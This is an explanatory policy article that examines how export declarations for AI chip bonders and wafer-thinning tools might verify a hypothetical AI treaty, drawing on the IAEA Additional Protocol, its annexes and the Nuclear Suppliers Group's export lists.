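# Export declarations for AI chip packaging tools on the model of the IAEA Additional Protocol

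## What the proposal is, and the tools and institutions it involves

Export declarations for AI chip packaging tools are a hypothetical way to check that states comply with a treaty on artificial intelligence. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where many states report their exports of nuclear equipment to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the proposal, states that export bonders, which join chips together, and thinning tools, which grind silicon wafers thin, would similarly report each exported machine to the body that verifies the AI treaty.

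No such treaty, verification body or list of machines exists. The machines and the nuclear precedent are real, but the link between them is conjecture. Diplomats have so far produced looser arrangements. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, reported in July that twenty-nine countries had signed a treaty to set up an intergovernmental AI body, but founding an organisation for cooperation falls far short of capping computing power and counting machines. The United States and China have a dialogue on "superintelligence" that is meant to cover testing practices, human control and a channel for incident alerts, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to create a framework with independent oversight by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls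 for independent oversight of AI risks*. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, it is still undecided who would have the power to enforce international rules.

### Why a treaty body would look for hidden chip production

Most detailed proposals for an AI treaty work by controlling hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the usual reasons. Training the most capable models takes enormous computing power, and only a few firms can make the chips that supply it. Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count, whereas anyone can copy code and data. The board concedes weak points, including smuggled chips and developers who rent data centres in another jurisdiction.

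*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the verifiers' job into three parts: preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. Success with new chips makes finding hidden ones far easier, because inspectors then have to search only once, when the treaty begins, rather than for as long as some plant keeps making undeclared chips.

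Secret data centres are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research organisation Epoch AI, which located the facilities housing about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a determined inspectorate would find more. But satellites reliably detect only data centres above roughly 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

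That argument is a reason to look upstream to the factories, where monitoring could focus on any of several stages of production. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Three companies make the special memory that AI chips need. TSMC also dominates the packaging stage, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. The notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It suggest monitoring memory, processors, packaging and key inputs such as lithography machines together. They add that machines matter as well as chips because an AI chip is useful for a few years, while the capacity to make chips can last much longer.

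Packaging is therefore one of several candidates, and not obviously the first. The argument for it is that a government that had stockpiled processors, or diverted them from a declared plant, would still need somewhere to join them to memory. Koopmanschap and Barten judge, however, that covert plants cannot make frontier AI chips today, because they would be too large and complex to build in secret. They expect the tracking of chip-making equipment to add to those controls later, as dangerous systems come to need fewer chips. If they are right, declarations would be more a preparation for the future than an urgent need. But their judgement concerns plants that make the chips themselves, and a secret packaging line fed with diverted parts would presumably be a smaller undertaking.

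### From memory wafer to AI chip

An AI chip is usually several chips in one package. A processor sits in the middle, next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by thinning ordinary memory chips, piling them up and wiring them together vertically. Advanced packaging joins processors and memory stacks closely in one package, and it is the last major stage in making the chip. The proposal concerns both the machines that stack the memory and those that join the stacks with the processor.

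The manufacturer makes the vertical wiring first, while the memory chips are still part of a wafer, the silicon disc that carries hundreds of them. It etches thousands of microscopic holes into each chip and fills them with copper. SK hynix, the South Korean company that developed the first HBM in 2013, calls these connections through-silicon vias. A chip in the current generation, HBM4, has more than 20,000 of them, according to ServeTheHome's industry conference report, *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

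**Thinning the wafer.** A thinning tool grinds or polishes a wafer until it is thin enough to stack. A finished HBM4 stack is 775 micrometres tall. Engineers want to fit sixteen memory chips into that height, which leaves less than 50 micrometres for each layer and the gap beneath it, or about half the thickness of a sheet of copier paper. In one automatic grinder from the Japanese toolmaker DISCO, a robot takes the wafer from a cassette, an arm sets it on a turning table, and two diamond wheels grind it in turn. The machine then washes and dries the wafer. Polishing after grinding makes the thin silicon harder to break. DISCO claims its equipment can thin wafers to under 5 micrometres, far thinner than HBM requires. Memory makers can also use chemical-mechanical polishing, and TrendForce's *Chip Tool Giants Accelerate Advanced Packaging Push* (2026) mentions equipment from the American firm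 Applied Materials that thins wafers this way before stacking.

Many other chipmakers also thin their wafers, which is a problem for a treaty. DISCO's *Development of DFG8561* (2025) describes thinning as a standard process and presents a new grinder intended for car and household-appliance microcontrollers, analog chips and sensors. DISCO's *Development of DP26* (2025) adds the tiny chips in radio tags. Wafer size doesn't reliably separate memory makers, who use 300-millimetre wafers, from the rest. The grinder described above takes only 200-millimetre wafers, and DISCO sells it for power electronics and some sensors. But the DFG8561 handles 300-millimetre wafers, and DISCO developed it partly because makers of car and appliance chips are moving to that size.

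**Stacking the memory chips.** After thinning, the manufacturer cuts the wafer into separate chips, and a thermocompression bonder, named for the heat and pressure it applies, places and joins them. It must place each chip precisely so that its contacts meet those of the chip below. Eitan's *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, a paper from the toolmaker ASMPT, gives a traditional placement error of under 2 micrometres and a target of under 0.8 for the tallest stacks. The machine it describes can apply up to 300 newtons of force and heat the chip to up to 400 °C.

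Manufacturers use bonders in different ways. In one method, the bonder lays a chip on a film, then melts the film and forms the joints, one chip at a time. Lau (2024), in *Cu-Cu hybrid bonding for high-bandwidth memory (HBM)*, reports that Samsung makes its HBM by thermocompression bonding. SK hynix instead heats the whole stack at once to melt its solder bumps, then fills the gaps with liquid epoxy. In the newer version of its process, SK hynix also gives each chip a short burst of heat as it lands, to fix it in place and keep it from warping. Both methods need a machine that can set one thin chip exactly on another, but that machine makes the final joint only in the film method. A treaty that defined a bonder too narrowly could cover one memory maker's equipment and leave out its rival's.

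Hybrid bonders join chips copper to copper, without solder. They place the chips at room temperature, and heating above 200 °C afterwards makes the bond permanent. ServeTheHome reports that SK hynix presents this as the way to build stacks of twenty chips or more. SK hynix's HBM4 is in production at twelve layers, and the sixteen-layer version is still going through qualification, so hybrid bonders will matter for HBM mostly in the coming years. They already have other uses. Lau notes that the Chinese company YMTC uses them for flash memory, the kind that stores files, and SemiAnalysis' *Hybrid Bonding Process Flow* lists phones, personal computers and server processors among their markets.

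**Joining memory and processor.** A bonder also places the finished stacks and the processor side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with very fine wiring. Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, twice as many as the previous generation, and the interposer carries them the short distance to the processor. SK hynix tests every stack before this step because one bad stack would waste space on an expensive interposer. Applied Materials' *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* says that today's advanced packages rely on thermocompression bonding with tiny solder bumps, and Eitan recommends ASMPT's machine for general-purpose processors and graphics chips as well as stacked memory.

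The presence of a bonder or a grinder therefore does not show that a factory makes AI chips, but a report of twenty exported bonders would probably be more useful to a verification body than a report of twenty grinders. Almost any chipmaker could be buying a grinder, whereas the market for thermocompression and hybrid bonders is more closely tied to AI chips. *AI reshapes back-end equipment*, Silicon Semiconductor's summary of a 2026 market study by Yole Group, lists both types of bonder among the key technologies for the next generation of AI packages. A packaging line also needs etching, film-coating, cleaning and inspection equipment, so a list limited to bonders and thinning tools would cover only some of the machines involved.

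### The IAEA and the Additional Protocol

The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under these checks, called safeguards, a state declares the material it holds, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. This worked poorly against a state that built things it never declared, as Iraq had done before 1991. The agency's member states responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997. A state that adds it to its safeguards agreement has to declare more and open more places to inspectors. Its declarations include quarterly reports of which listed nuclear equipment it has exported, how much, and where it went. The IAEA can therefore learn of a sale from the seller even when the buyer does not report it, and an AI treaty would borrow this feature. *An International Agreement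 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) already cites another IAEA practice, round-the-clock surveillance, as a precedent for monitoring how data centres use their chips.

### Licences, control lists and declarations

News about chip exports is mostly about whether governments permit sales. An export control list names the goods that a company may not ship without its government's consent, and an export licence gives that consent for a particular sale or set of sales. For example, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the US government restricts China's access to high-end chips but has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 processors under licence.

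In this proposal, an export declaration is a state's report to an international body that a listed item has left its territory. The report gives the quantity, destination and date, but does not stop the export. The term can be confusing because customs offices also use it for the form an exporter files with its own government when goods cross the border, which international inspectors don't necessarily see.

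If a company in one country sells six bonders to a packaging plant in another, the seller's government first checks whether bonders are on its control list. If they are, the company applies for a licence, which officials may refuse. Once the machines have shipped, a government bound by a declaration scheme would report to the verification body that six bonders had gone to that plant. A government can license a sale without reporting it abroad, and it can also report sales that need no licence.

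Writers on AI treaties tend to discuss both requiring permission for exports and collecting information about them. Scher and Thiergart discuss shared export controls, under which a sale would in effect need a licence from an international authority, and separately suggest that an international body track components and chip-making machines. They rate the feasibility of that tracking as medium and estimate that it would take one to three years. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restricting access to critical equipment, which also concerns permission. A declaration would be less demanding for a supplier state than a veto over its sales, so it might be easier to negotiate, although toolmakers could well object to disclosing their customers' names.

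The verification body would learn correspondingly less. If the six bonders went to a plant that the importing state had declared, inspectors could compare the reported number with the machines on the factory floor. If they went to an address missing from that state's declarations, the body would have grounds to ask why, and it would be more likely to get a good answer if the treaty let inspectors visit the site.

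## How export declarations work under the Additional Protocol

The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) uses an invented sale to show officials how to fill in the export form. Ruritania, an imaginary state, exports three copper-vapour lasers, a type that can be used to enrich uranium, to Lasers Limited in Exportania, also imaginary. The lasers leave on 15 May 2001, and Ruritania reports the sale to the IAEA on 11 August in one line of a table. A real declaration would follow the same steps.

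### What the exporting state reports

Ruritania has to report the lasers because they are on Annex II, the Additional Protocol's list of nuclear equipment and materials. The standard text for these agreements is the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (document INFCIRC/540, 1997). Under its Article 2.a.(ix)(a), a state must declare the identity, quantity, location of intended use in the receiving state, and date or expected date of export for each export of a listed item.

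The declaration identifies the lasers by type, the maker's name and address, and three serial numbers, and gives their location as a street address in Exportania. The IAEA wants the address of the organisation that will use the item, so a dealer's office would not be acceptable. But the exporting state will often have to rely on what the buyer tells it, and the article does not require a second report if the buyer later moves the lasers across town or sells them to another local firm.

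States must declare most equipment from the first item exported, but some materials have thresholds. A state must declare nuclear-grade graphite, which reactors can use to slow neutrons, only once its exports to one country pass 30 tonnes in twelve months. The exporting government also decides whether the graphite is for reactor use. Ruritania declares 34 tonnes in June 2001 and another 21 tonnes to the same customer in November, presumably because the first shipment had already put its exports over the limit.

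Under Article 3, each quarterly report is due within sixty days of the quarter's end. A state that takes all the time allowed could report a shipment from 1 January on 30 May, five months later. That may be soon enough for a nuclear programme that takes years to build. Whether it would be soon enough for bonders depends on how quickly a buyer could start using them. A state that has exported nothing still submits the form, marked "Nothing to declare", so the IAEA can tell an empty quarter from a missing report.

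The IAEA deals with governments, so each government has to get the facts from its own companies. In the United States, an exporter reports to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security within 15 days of the end of the quarter. That leaves officials about 45 days to compile the national declaration. The US government's *Report Handbook for Sites of IAEA-Selected Facilities* (2011) includes the export form, AP-M. The company enters:

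- the item's paragraph number in Annex II
- its dimensions, capacity, throughput and material, where these apply
- its serial or model number, and the manufacturer's name and address
- the number of items, or the weight
- the importer's name and the physical address where the item will be in use
- a single date of export

A company official must sign a separate page certifying that the information is true and complete. The export form has no box for the price or for what the buyer plans to make. A toolmaker could fill in much the same form for a bonder, which also has a model number, a serial number and a throughput.

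The reporting work looks modest. The companion *Report Handbook for Locations*, which covers places outside the selected sites, estimates that about 129 companies and other organisations would have to report, taking a total of 3,357 hours a year (about 26 hours each) and costing $139,142. The handbook for selected sites estimates only 844 hours and $43,205 for the same number of respondents. Both estimates cover every kind of report under the American Protocol, so exports account for only part of them.

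### What the importing state confirms

Under Article 2.a.(ix)(b), an importing state has to confirm a delivery only when the IAEA specifically asks, so Exportania does not have to report the lasers' arrival unless it receives a request. It then has sixty days to answer. The agency tells the importing state which state declared the export, and passes on the description, quantity and address. The importing state replies with the date of arrival or the words "not received". In another of the IAEA's examples, Ruritania confirms that one of its reactors has received 24 control rods, and lists their numbers. American importers also have to name the building where the item is, and if necessary the room.

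The IAEA's staff had wanted much broader reporting. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, trace the rule to a February 1992 proposal under which most states would have reported their stocks of sensitive equipment, domestic production, exports and imports. Canada opposed reporting production, the United States opposed reporting production and stocks, and Japan opposed the whole proposal. In May the staff dropped stocks and production but kept imports. The European Community then pointed out that many countries did not license equipment imports, so their governments would not necessarily know what had come in. It suggested relying on the exporters' information and asking the receiving country to confirm delivery.

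When states negotiated the Protocol in 1996, they also disagreed about whether to report export licences or actual exports. Spain wanted states to report the licences they had approved. China wanted them to report actual exports and imports. The United States favoured reports of actual exports, with importers confirming on request, and the final text follows this approach. Shipments give the IAEA better evidence than licences because a licensed sale may never happen.

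### Manufacture at home

A state that builds its own centrifuges may not import any, in which case its suppliers' reports would not reveal them. Annex I partly addresses this problem. It lists fifteen activities, nearly all of them the manufacture or assembly of nuclear equipment and materials, such as centrifuge rotor tubes, reactor control rods and heavy water. A state must describe the scale of operations at each place where one of these activities takes place, and update the description by 15 May each year.

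In the IAEA's example, a Ruritanian firm called Rotating Machines makes rotor tubes and assembles centrifuges for a pilot enrichment plant. It could make about 200 a year but made only 20 in the period. Negotiators argued over how much of this kind of information states should reveal. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the American delegation said that a gross disparity between a state's declared capacity and its actual production might point to hidden activities. Germany replied that order-of-magnitude estimates were enough to detect such risks, and Belgium worried that firms would be reluctant to release production figures. The compromise was that states would declare the "scale of operations". A state does not have to declare a factory that could make listed items but isn't doing so.

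The staff also argued for keeping maintenance on the list, because a state might use sensitive equipment without making it but would almost certainly have to get it serviced. Several delegations wanted the word removed, and the final list does not include it. The same argument would presumably apply to packaging tools, since a factory that bought its bonders years ago still needs parts and repairs.

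The two annexes are more useful together. If a factory makes far more rotor tubes than its own country's programme needs, the rest should appear in the export declarations. The IAEA's invented documents contain a mismatch between the two, probably by accident, that an analyst would want explained in real declarations. Ruritania exports graphite from a company called United Carbon, but its sample list of domestic manufacturers names a different graphite producer and omits United Carbon.

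Neither annex covers the machines that make the listed items. Goodman and Stern (2023), in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, note that manufacturers typically shape rotor tubes on flow-forming or filament-winding machines, which also have non-nuclear uses. A state must declare its manufacture and export of rotor tubes, but it can export a winding machine without telling the IAEA. This is awkward for the proposal, because a bonder is a production machine with several uses and so resembles the winding machine more than the rotor tube.

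### How analysts use the declarations

Goodman worked at the US State Department and Stern at the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory. They describe in some detail how IAEA analysts in Vienna cross-check exports against imports. The analysts had long done this for nuclear material, which the shipping and receiving states both routinely report. For equipment, the importing state reports only if the IAEA asks, so the IAEA first has to decide that a shipment is worth asking about.

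Analysts also compare the declarations with open trade data. If published data suggest a nuclear-related shipment from Ruritania that is missing from its declaration, the IAEA has an inconsistency to resolve. This checks the exporter, whereas a request for confirmation mainly checks the importer. The check depends on the quality of the data. Goodman and Stern say that analysts consider how reliable and detailed each source is, and they describe follow-up when several reliable sources suggest a gap.

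A third use is to build a timeline, since a series of purchases can indicate when a state started or stopped an activity. Goodman and Stern report that the IAEA has occasionally dated the start or end of certain activities this way, and that some of the timelines contradicted other information the agency had received. But they credit other trade and procurement data as well as declared exports, so it is hard to know how much the declarations contributed.

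Export declarations are perhaps most valuable where the IAEA has little other information. If Exportania has no Protocol, it doesn't have to confirm that it bought the lasers or describe its factories, but Ruritania still has to report the sale. Exporters' reports are similarly valuable when the buyer has so little nuclear material that it has a simplified safeguards agreement, or when it has just joined the Protocol and the IAEA is still checking its first declarations. Analysts also use trade data to judge what a state's industry could do, which helps them work out the possible routes to a weapon and decide where to concentrate inspections.

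Goodman and Stern give no count of declarations or mismatches, and they name no state where an export declaration exposed something hidden. Their account is good evidence that analysts find the data useful, but it can't be used to estimate how often declarations expose something hidden. The IAEA's annual safeguards reports, as Rosenthal and colleagues described them in 2010, did not fill this gap because they gave general results for the Protocols but not results for individual states.

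### From a question to a visit

Suppose Exportania confirms it has the lasers but has never declared any work on laser enrichment. Under Article 2.c, the IAEA can ask it to amplify or clarify its declarations. If the answer does not fit with other information, the agency can raise a formal question or inconsistency under Article 4.d. It must then give Exportania a chance to explain before drawing any conclusion. It must also do so before asking for a visit, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

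The next step is complementary access, the IAEA's right to visit certain places under the Protocol. Article 4 bars the IAEA from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it cannot work through a list of imports and inspect each one. If the lasers are on a declared nuclear site, inspectors may go to any place on that site on a selective basis, without needing a question to resolve. If the lasers are somewhere else, inspectors may visit the location that Exportania gave when it confirmed the import, but only to resolve a question about the declarations or an inconsistency in them.

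The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice before a visit, with its reasons. At an import location, inspectors may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and examine production and shipping records. A state that is unable to let them in must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means, without delay, which is a weaker obligation than having to grant access.

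Article 5 also limits the right to visit an import location to places that the importing state itself has identified, so the address in Ruritania's declaration is not enough. If Exportania answers "not received", the IAEA learns that the two governments contradict each other, which is valuable, but it has no import location to visit under this rule. This may be why the IAEA asks importing states to make their answers specific enough to support a request for access.

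The agency could still choose the address itself under a different part of Article 5. But it would first have to take environmental samples, such as soil, water or surface smears, and could look around only if the results did not settle the matter. This works reasonably well for enrichment, since handling uranium tends to leave traces. Lasers still in their crates would leave none, and a bonder presumably wouldn't leave anything so distinctive even when running. An AI treaty that copied these rules word for word would therefore be weakest when an importer denied having received the machines.

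Inspectors can visit a factory when a state declares an Annex I activity there, but not just because the state reports an export from it. Coolant pumps for reactors, for example, are on Annex II, but their manufacture is not on Annex I. A state must report each pump it exports, but the IAEA has no comparable right to visit the pump factory and look at its shipping records unless the factory is on a nuclear site or the state has declared it for another reason.

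### Keeping trade secrets

Article 15 requires the IAEA to maintain "a stringent regime" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets. The regime must include principles for handling confidential information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for dealing with breaches. The Board of Governors, a body of member states that oversees the agency, approves the regime and reviews it periodically. A state can also ask for managed access, in which it agrees with the IAEA on arrangements that keep inspectors from seeing sensitive information during a visit. These arrangements must still let the inspectors do their job.

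Several governments had wanted the Protocol to include more detail on confidentiality. Japan pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an annex on the subject. Germany proposed that every member state treat a leak by an IAEA employee as a breach of its own secrecy laws, and South Korea suggested an independent commission to enforce the rules. The IAEA's staff successfully argued that the Protocol should state a clear duty and leave the specific measures to be set outside it, because practical protections would need constant updating.

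Spain said during the talks that the agency had never had a problem with confidentiality, and Rosenthal and colleagues, writing in 2010, knew of no violation of the older, shorter confidentiality rule in existing safeguards agreements. This record is encouraging for a system that would collect toolmakers' order data, but a new organisation would have no such record of its own, and rivals might pay a good deal to learn how many bonders each chipmaker is buying.

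### Which states have to report

By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had an Additional Protocol in force (IAEA, 2025). The other 47 have no duty under a Protocol to declare their equipment exports. Signing a Protocol is not enough to create this duty. Algeria, for example, signed in February 2018, but its Protocol had not entered into force by the end of 2024 (IAEA, *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, 2024).

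Even with declarations, the IAEA can take a long time to conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. In 2024, according to JAEA, Japan's nuclear research agency, 137 states had both a Protocol and a comprehensive agreement, meaning one that covers all their nuclear material. The IAEA reached that conclusion for 75 of them and was still assessing whether 61 others might have undeclared material or activities. It draws this "broader conclusion" only after it has evaluated everything it knows about a state, from export declarations and many other sources, made any necessary visits and dealt with every open question.

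States with comprehensive agreements have to accept every measure in the model text. A nuclear-weapon state instead negotiates a Protocol containing only the measures that it considers useful for non-proliferation and consistent with its treaty obligations. All five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, including the United States and China, now have a Protocol.

American practice on equipment exports closely follows the Model Additional Protocol. Companies must report exports of any item on the Annex II list every quarter, and importers must answer when the IAEA asks about a delivery. China negotiated its Protocol separately, so the American terms don't show which equipment exports it covers. In 1996, China argued for reporting both exports and imports. It had also promised in 1991 to tell the IAEA about its exports of nuclear material to states without nuclear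 weapons, and Goodman and Stern say this promise later became legally binding. But it concerns uranium and plutonium rather than equipment.

Letting the nuclear-weapon states choose which measures to accept did limited damage to the IAEA's work, because the agency was mainly looking for weapons programmes in countries that had promised not to have any. An AI treaty could hardly allow the same choice, because the United States and China would probably be the two countries that the other parties most wanted to check, and each would most want to check the other.

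### Accounting for nuclear material

Reports on equipment are a late addition to a system that measures nuclear material. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement accounts for natural uranium in kilograms, and for plutonium and enriched uranium in grams. If its books show 500 grams of plutonium and the inspectors find 450, the state has to explain the 50-gram difference.

The IAEA does nothing similar for equipment. The staff's first proposal in 1992 would have come close, because reports of stocks, production, imports and exports would together have let the IAEA keep a running count of each type of equipment in each country. Without reports of stocks, the IAEA may learn that three lasers went to Exportania, but not how many Exportania already had or whether the older ones still work, so it has no total that would show if a laser were missing.

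The IAEA uses the equipment data to test whether a state's account of its nuclear programme makes sense. If a country that has declared no enrichment receives lasers, its account may be incomplete. But the lasers cannot enrich anything without uranium. The country would have to divert uranium from its declared stock, which material accounting is meant to detect, or obtain it secretly, which the Protocol's separate declarations for mines and raw uranium make harder. The IAEA can tolerate gaps in the trade data because it also has measurements of uranium and plutonium.

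No treaty body currently counts the items that bonders and grinders handle. The nearest equivalent to uranium would be the processors and memory stacks that go into an AI chip. Inspectors would need reliable figures for those before they could learn as much from a missing bonder as the IAEA learns from an unexplained laser.

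## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the list that stopped being updated

The equipment list in Annex II came from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), 48 governments that agree on common rules for their nuclear exports. The IAEA adopted a copy in 1997 and had not changed it by 2023, while the NSG kept revising the original. An AI treaty would also need people to write and update its list of bonders and thinning tools, in an industry that changes much faster than nuclear power.

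### A club of exporting governments

The group formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which showed that a country could misuse technology it had bought for peaceful purposes. Seven exporters, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan, met in London the following year. More governments joined, and the group published its first guidelines in 1978. The guidelines allow a participant to sell reactor or enrichment equipment to a state without nuclear weapons only if that state has accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities and its government has given formal assurances.

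The NSG leaves almost everything else to national governments. Its guidelines are not legally binding, according to its description of itself in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Participants apply them through their own laws, and each decides licence applications itself. The group changes its rules by consensus at a yearly meeting. It has no formal secretariat or general budget, so Japan's mission in Vienna keeps the records, the United States runs the information-sharing system and Germany hosts the website. It has no inspectors and depends on the IAEA to check what buyers do with the goods.

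Participants tell one another when they refuse to license the sale of a dual-use item, which has both nuclear and ordinary civilian uses. The other governments must then consult the one that refused before approving a similar sale, so a buyer can't take a rejected order to another country without anyone noticing.

An export declaration shows who received an item, but it takes a refusal notice to show who tried to buy one and was turned down. In January 1997, according to Rosenthal and colleagues, IAEA staff told the states negotiating the Additional Protocol that it would be most useful to hear about licences granted and denied, and about actual exports and imports. The final text does not require states to report refusals.

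One NSG arrangement looks more like a declaration scheme. In 2008 the group agreed to allow civil nuclear sales to India, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and participants undertook to report the specifically nuclear transfers to India that they approve. But they report only to the other suppliers, so the arrangement lets exporters monitor each other.

### Two lists and two kinds of test

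The NSG's older list is called the Trigger List because selling an item on it triggers the requirement for IAEA safeguards in the receiving country. It covers equipment and materials "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium. The quoted phrase comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Zangger Committee, a separate group of exporters, had already drawn up a list to interpret the phrase, and the NSG's list is slightly broader.

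A centrifuge rotor tube passes this test, but the winding machine that shapes it does not. According to Goodman and Stern, the IAEA's investigation in Iraq from 1990 onwards found that the country's secret weapons programme had relied on imports of dual-use goods, which the test leaves out, as well as Trigger List items. The NSG's own account describes, without naming the country, how a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sought uncontrolled dual-use items to build Trigger List equipment itself.

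The NSG responded in 1992 with a second list, for dual-use items. The Trigger List is illustrative, so an official often has to judge whether a particular pump or vessel is nuclear equipment, but the dual-use list is meant to be definitive. Its entries are narrow and technical, and cover only items the group considers "significant" and "controllable". In 2025, for example, the group revised the entry for turboexpanders, machines that chill a gas by letting it expand. The change brought the listed outlet temperatures into line with how the machines run and added helium, according to slides the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) presented at a treaty conference in New York.

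If an AI treaty covered only tools "especially designed or prepared" for AI chips, a toolmaker could truthfully say that its bonder also packages server processors or phone chips, and its government would have nothing to report. The drafters would probably have to define bonders by measurable properties, such as how precisely they place a chip.

In 2004 the NSG also adopted a "catch-all" rule, which lets governments control unlisted items that are, or may be, intended for a nuclear weapons programme. Such a rule would be harder to use for declarations of packaging tools, because exporters would file only if they suspected a buyer of running a secret chip plant, and that suspicion would be much more urgent to report than a tool's serial number.

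### How the suppliers' list reached the IAEA

The IAEA staff's reduced proposal of May 1992 came with an equipment list based on those of the Zangger Committee and the NSG. Unlike the staff's first plan, the proposal did not provide for verifying the reports. Developed countries generally supported it, but the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, asked for more time. The Board of Governors sent the proposal back for revision and let states start reporting voluntarily in the meantime.

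By February 1993 most of the major supplier states had told the IAEA that they would provide significant parts of the information. The Board then endorsed what became known as the Voluntary Reporting Scheme. The Group of 77 went along with it after asking for four clarifications:

- reporting was voluntary
- the scheme did not provide for verification
- using the NSG's list did not imply approval of the NSG, to which none of these states belonged
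- changes to the NSG's list would not enter the scheme until the Board approved them

The Board accepted all four points and endorsed the list "as a practical measure and for reasons of convenience only". The fourth point had the most lasting effect. The staff had envisaged states using the NSG's list "as amended from time to time", which might have applied each change automatically, but now someone had to bring each change to the Board. The staff did so twice, in December 1994 and in March 1996, when the Board approved a new specification for nuclear-grade graphite. According to Goodman and Stern, the staff have proposed no changes to the scheme's list since 1997.

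When states negotiated the Additional Protocol, they took the scheme's list and made reporting compulsory, with very little argument. Germany said the negotiators should accept the annex as it stood, and Austria wanted only to remove the word "voluntary". *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2023) explains the choice as a practical one that saved the negotiators from drawing up a new list. Mayhew works at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a think tank.

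Historians of the Protocol disagree slightly about which edition of the Trigger List was copied into Annex II. Goodman and Stern say it was the April 1994 edition, while Rosenthal and colleagues say it was the October 1995 one. The March 1996 change may explain the disagreement, since it brought the graphite entry into line with the later edition. Either edition was more than a year old when the Board approved the Protocol in May 1997.

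### Why dual-use equipment stayed off the reporting list

The staff did consider dual-use items. Their first two drafts of the Protocol would have had states report on "specified nuclear-related dual use equipment and material", with the Board deciding later which items to specify. This phrase disappeared in the third draft. Rosenthal and colleagues treat it as absorbed into a broader phrase that covered the existing list and any other equipment the Board might specify. The Board could therefore still specify dual-use items in principle, but the text no longer mentioned them separately.

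In January 1997 Belgium proposed limiting the reports to items "especially designed or prepared for nuclear uses". The United States objected that this wording would make reporting depend on what the exporting country believed or intended, and said that technical parameters would be better. The committee also turned down proposals to put the phrase in the title of Annex II. But the annex's entries came from the Trigger List and relied on the same phrase, so the test the United States had objected to remained in the list.

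States argued more fully over Annex I, the list of manufacturing activities, where the staff had included tritium, beryllium and boron-10. All three have nuclear and non-nuclear uses. Australia, New Zealand and others wanted to keep tritium because it is used in thermonuclear and boosted weapons. Japan replied that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb without first having an atomic bomb, so safeguards that prevented atomic bombs would also prevent hydrogen bombs. France and Canada also wanted tritium left out. The committee dropped all three materials, and its chairman encouraged states to volunteer the information instead.

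During the same talks, the United States wanted Annex I to cover equipment that a state used to separate lighter elements but could adapt to uranium. Germany answered that governments shouldn't be expected to recognise every non-nuclear technology that someone might adapt. An official deciding whether a bonder sold for phone chips could stack AI memory would have a similar problem.

The record does not show that states considered a list of dual-use equipment for Annex II and rejected it on its merits. More likely, they left such equipment out because they already had one list that nobody wanted to reopen and had little desire to negotiate another. This is odd because Iraq's imports were a large part of the reason for reforming safeguards. The dual-use goods among those imports led the NSG to write a new list, but the IAEA's routine export reports cover only the older one.

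*Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023) summarises a panel of safeguards specialists that included an IAEA participant. The panel noted that negotiators had worded the title of Annex II to avoid ruling out the later addition of dual-use items, and suggested that the IAEA could now consider adding some from the NSG's second list.

### The amendment rule nobody has used

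Most negotiators expected to update the annexes from time to time but disagreed over who should approve the changes. Spain wanted approval from both the IAEA's Board and its General Conference, where all member states sit, because some states were not always on the Board. Egypt wanted each state to approve changes for itself. Finland would have let a state enter a reservation before a change took effect. The objection to giving each state a say was that the process would become cumbersome and reporting duties would differ from country to country.

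Belgium suggested the compromise that became Article 16.b, which lets the Board amend either annex on the advice of an "open-ended" working group of experts, meaning one that any member state can join. An amendment takes effect four months after the Board adopts it and applies to every state with a Protocol, including those not on the Board. On paper, this is much faster than negotiating a change to the Protocol itself would be.

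Yet by 2023, twenty-six years later, nobody had formally proposed amending either annex, and there is no public sign that the Board has acted since. The IAEA's staff came closest in 2006, when they suggested that a committee on strengthening safeguards recommend reviewing the annexes. The committee could not agree on any recommendations. Mayhew blames this partly on the politics that drove the committee from the start.

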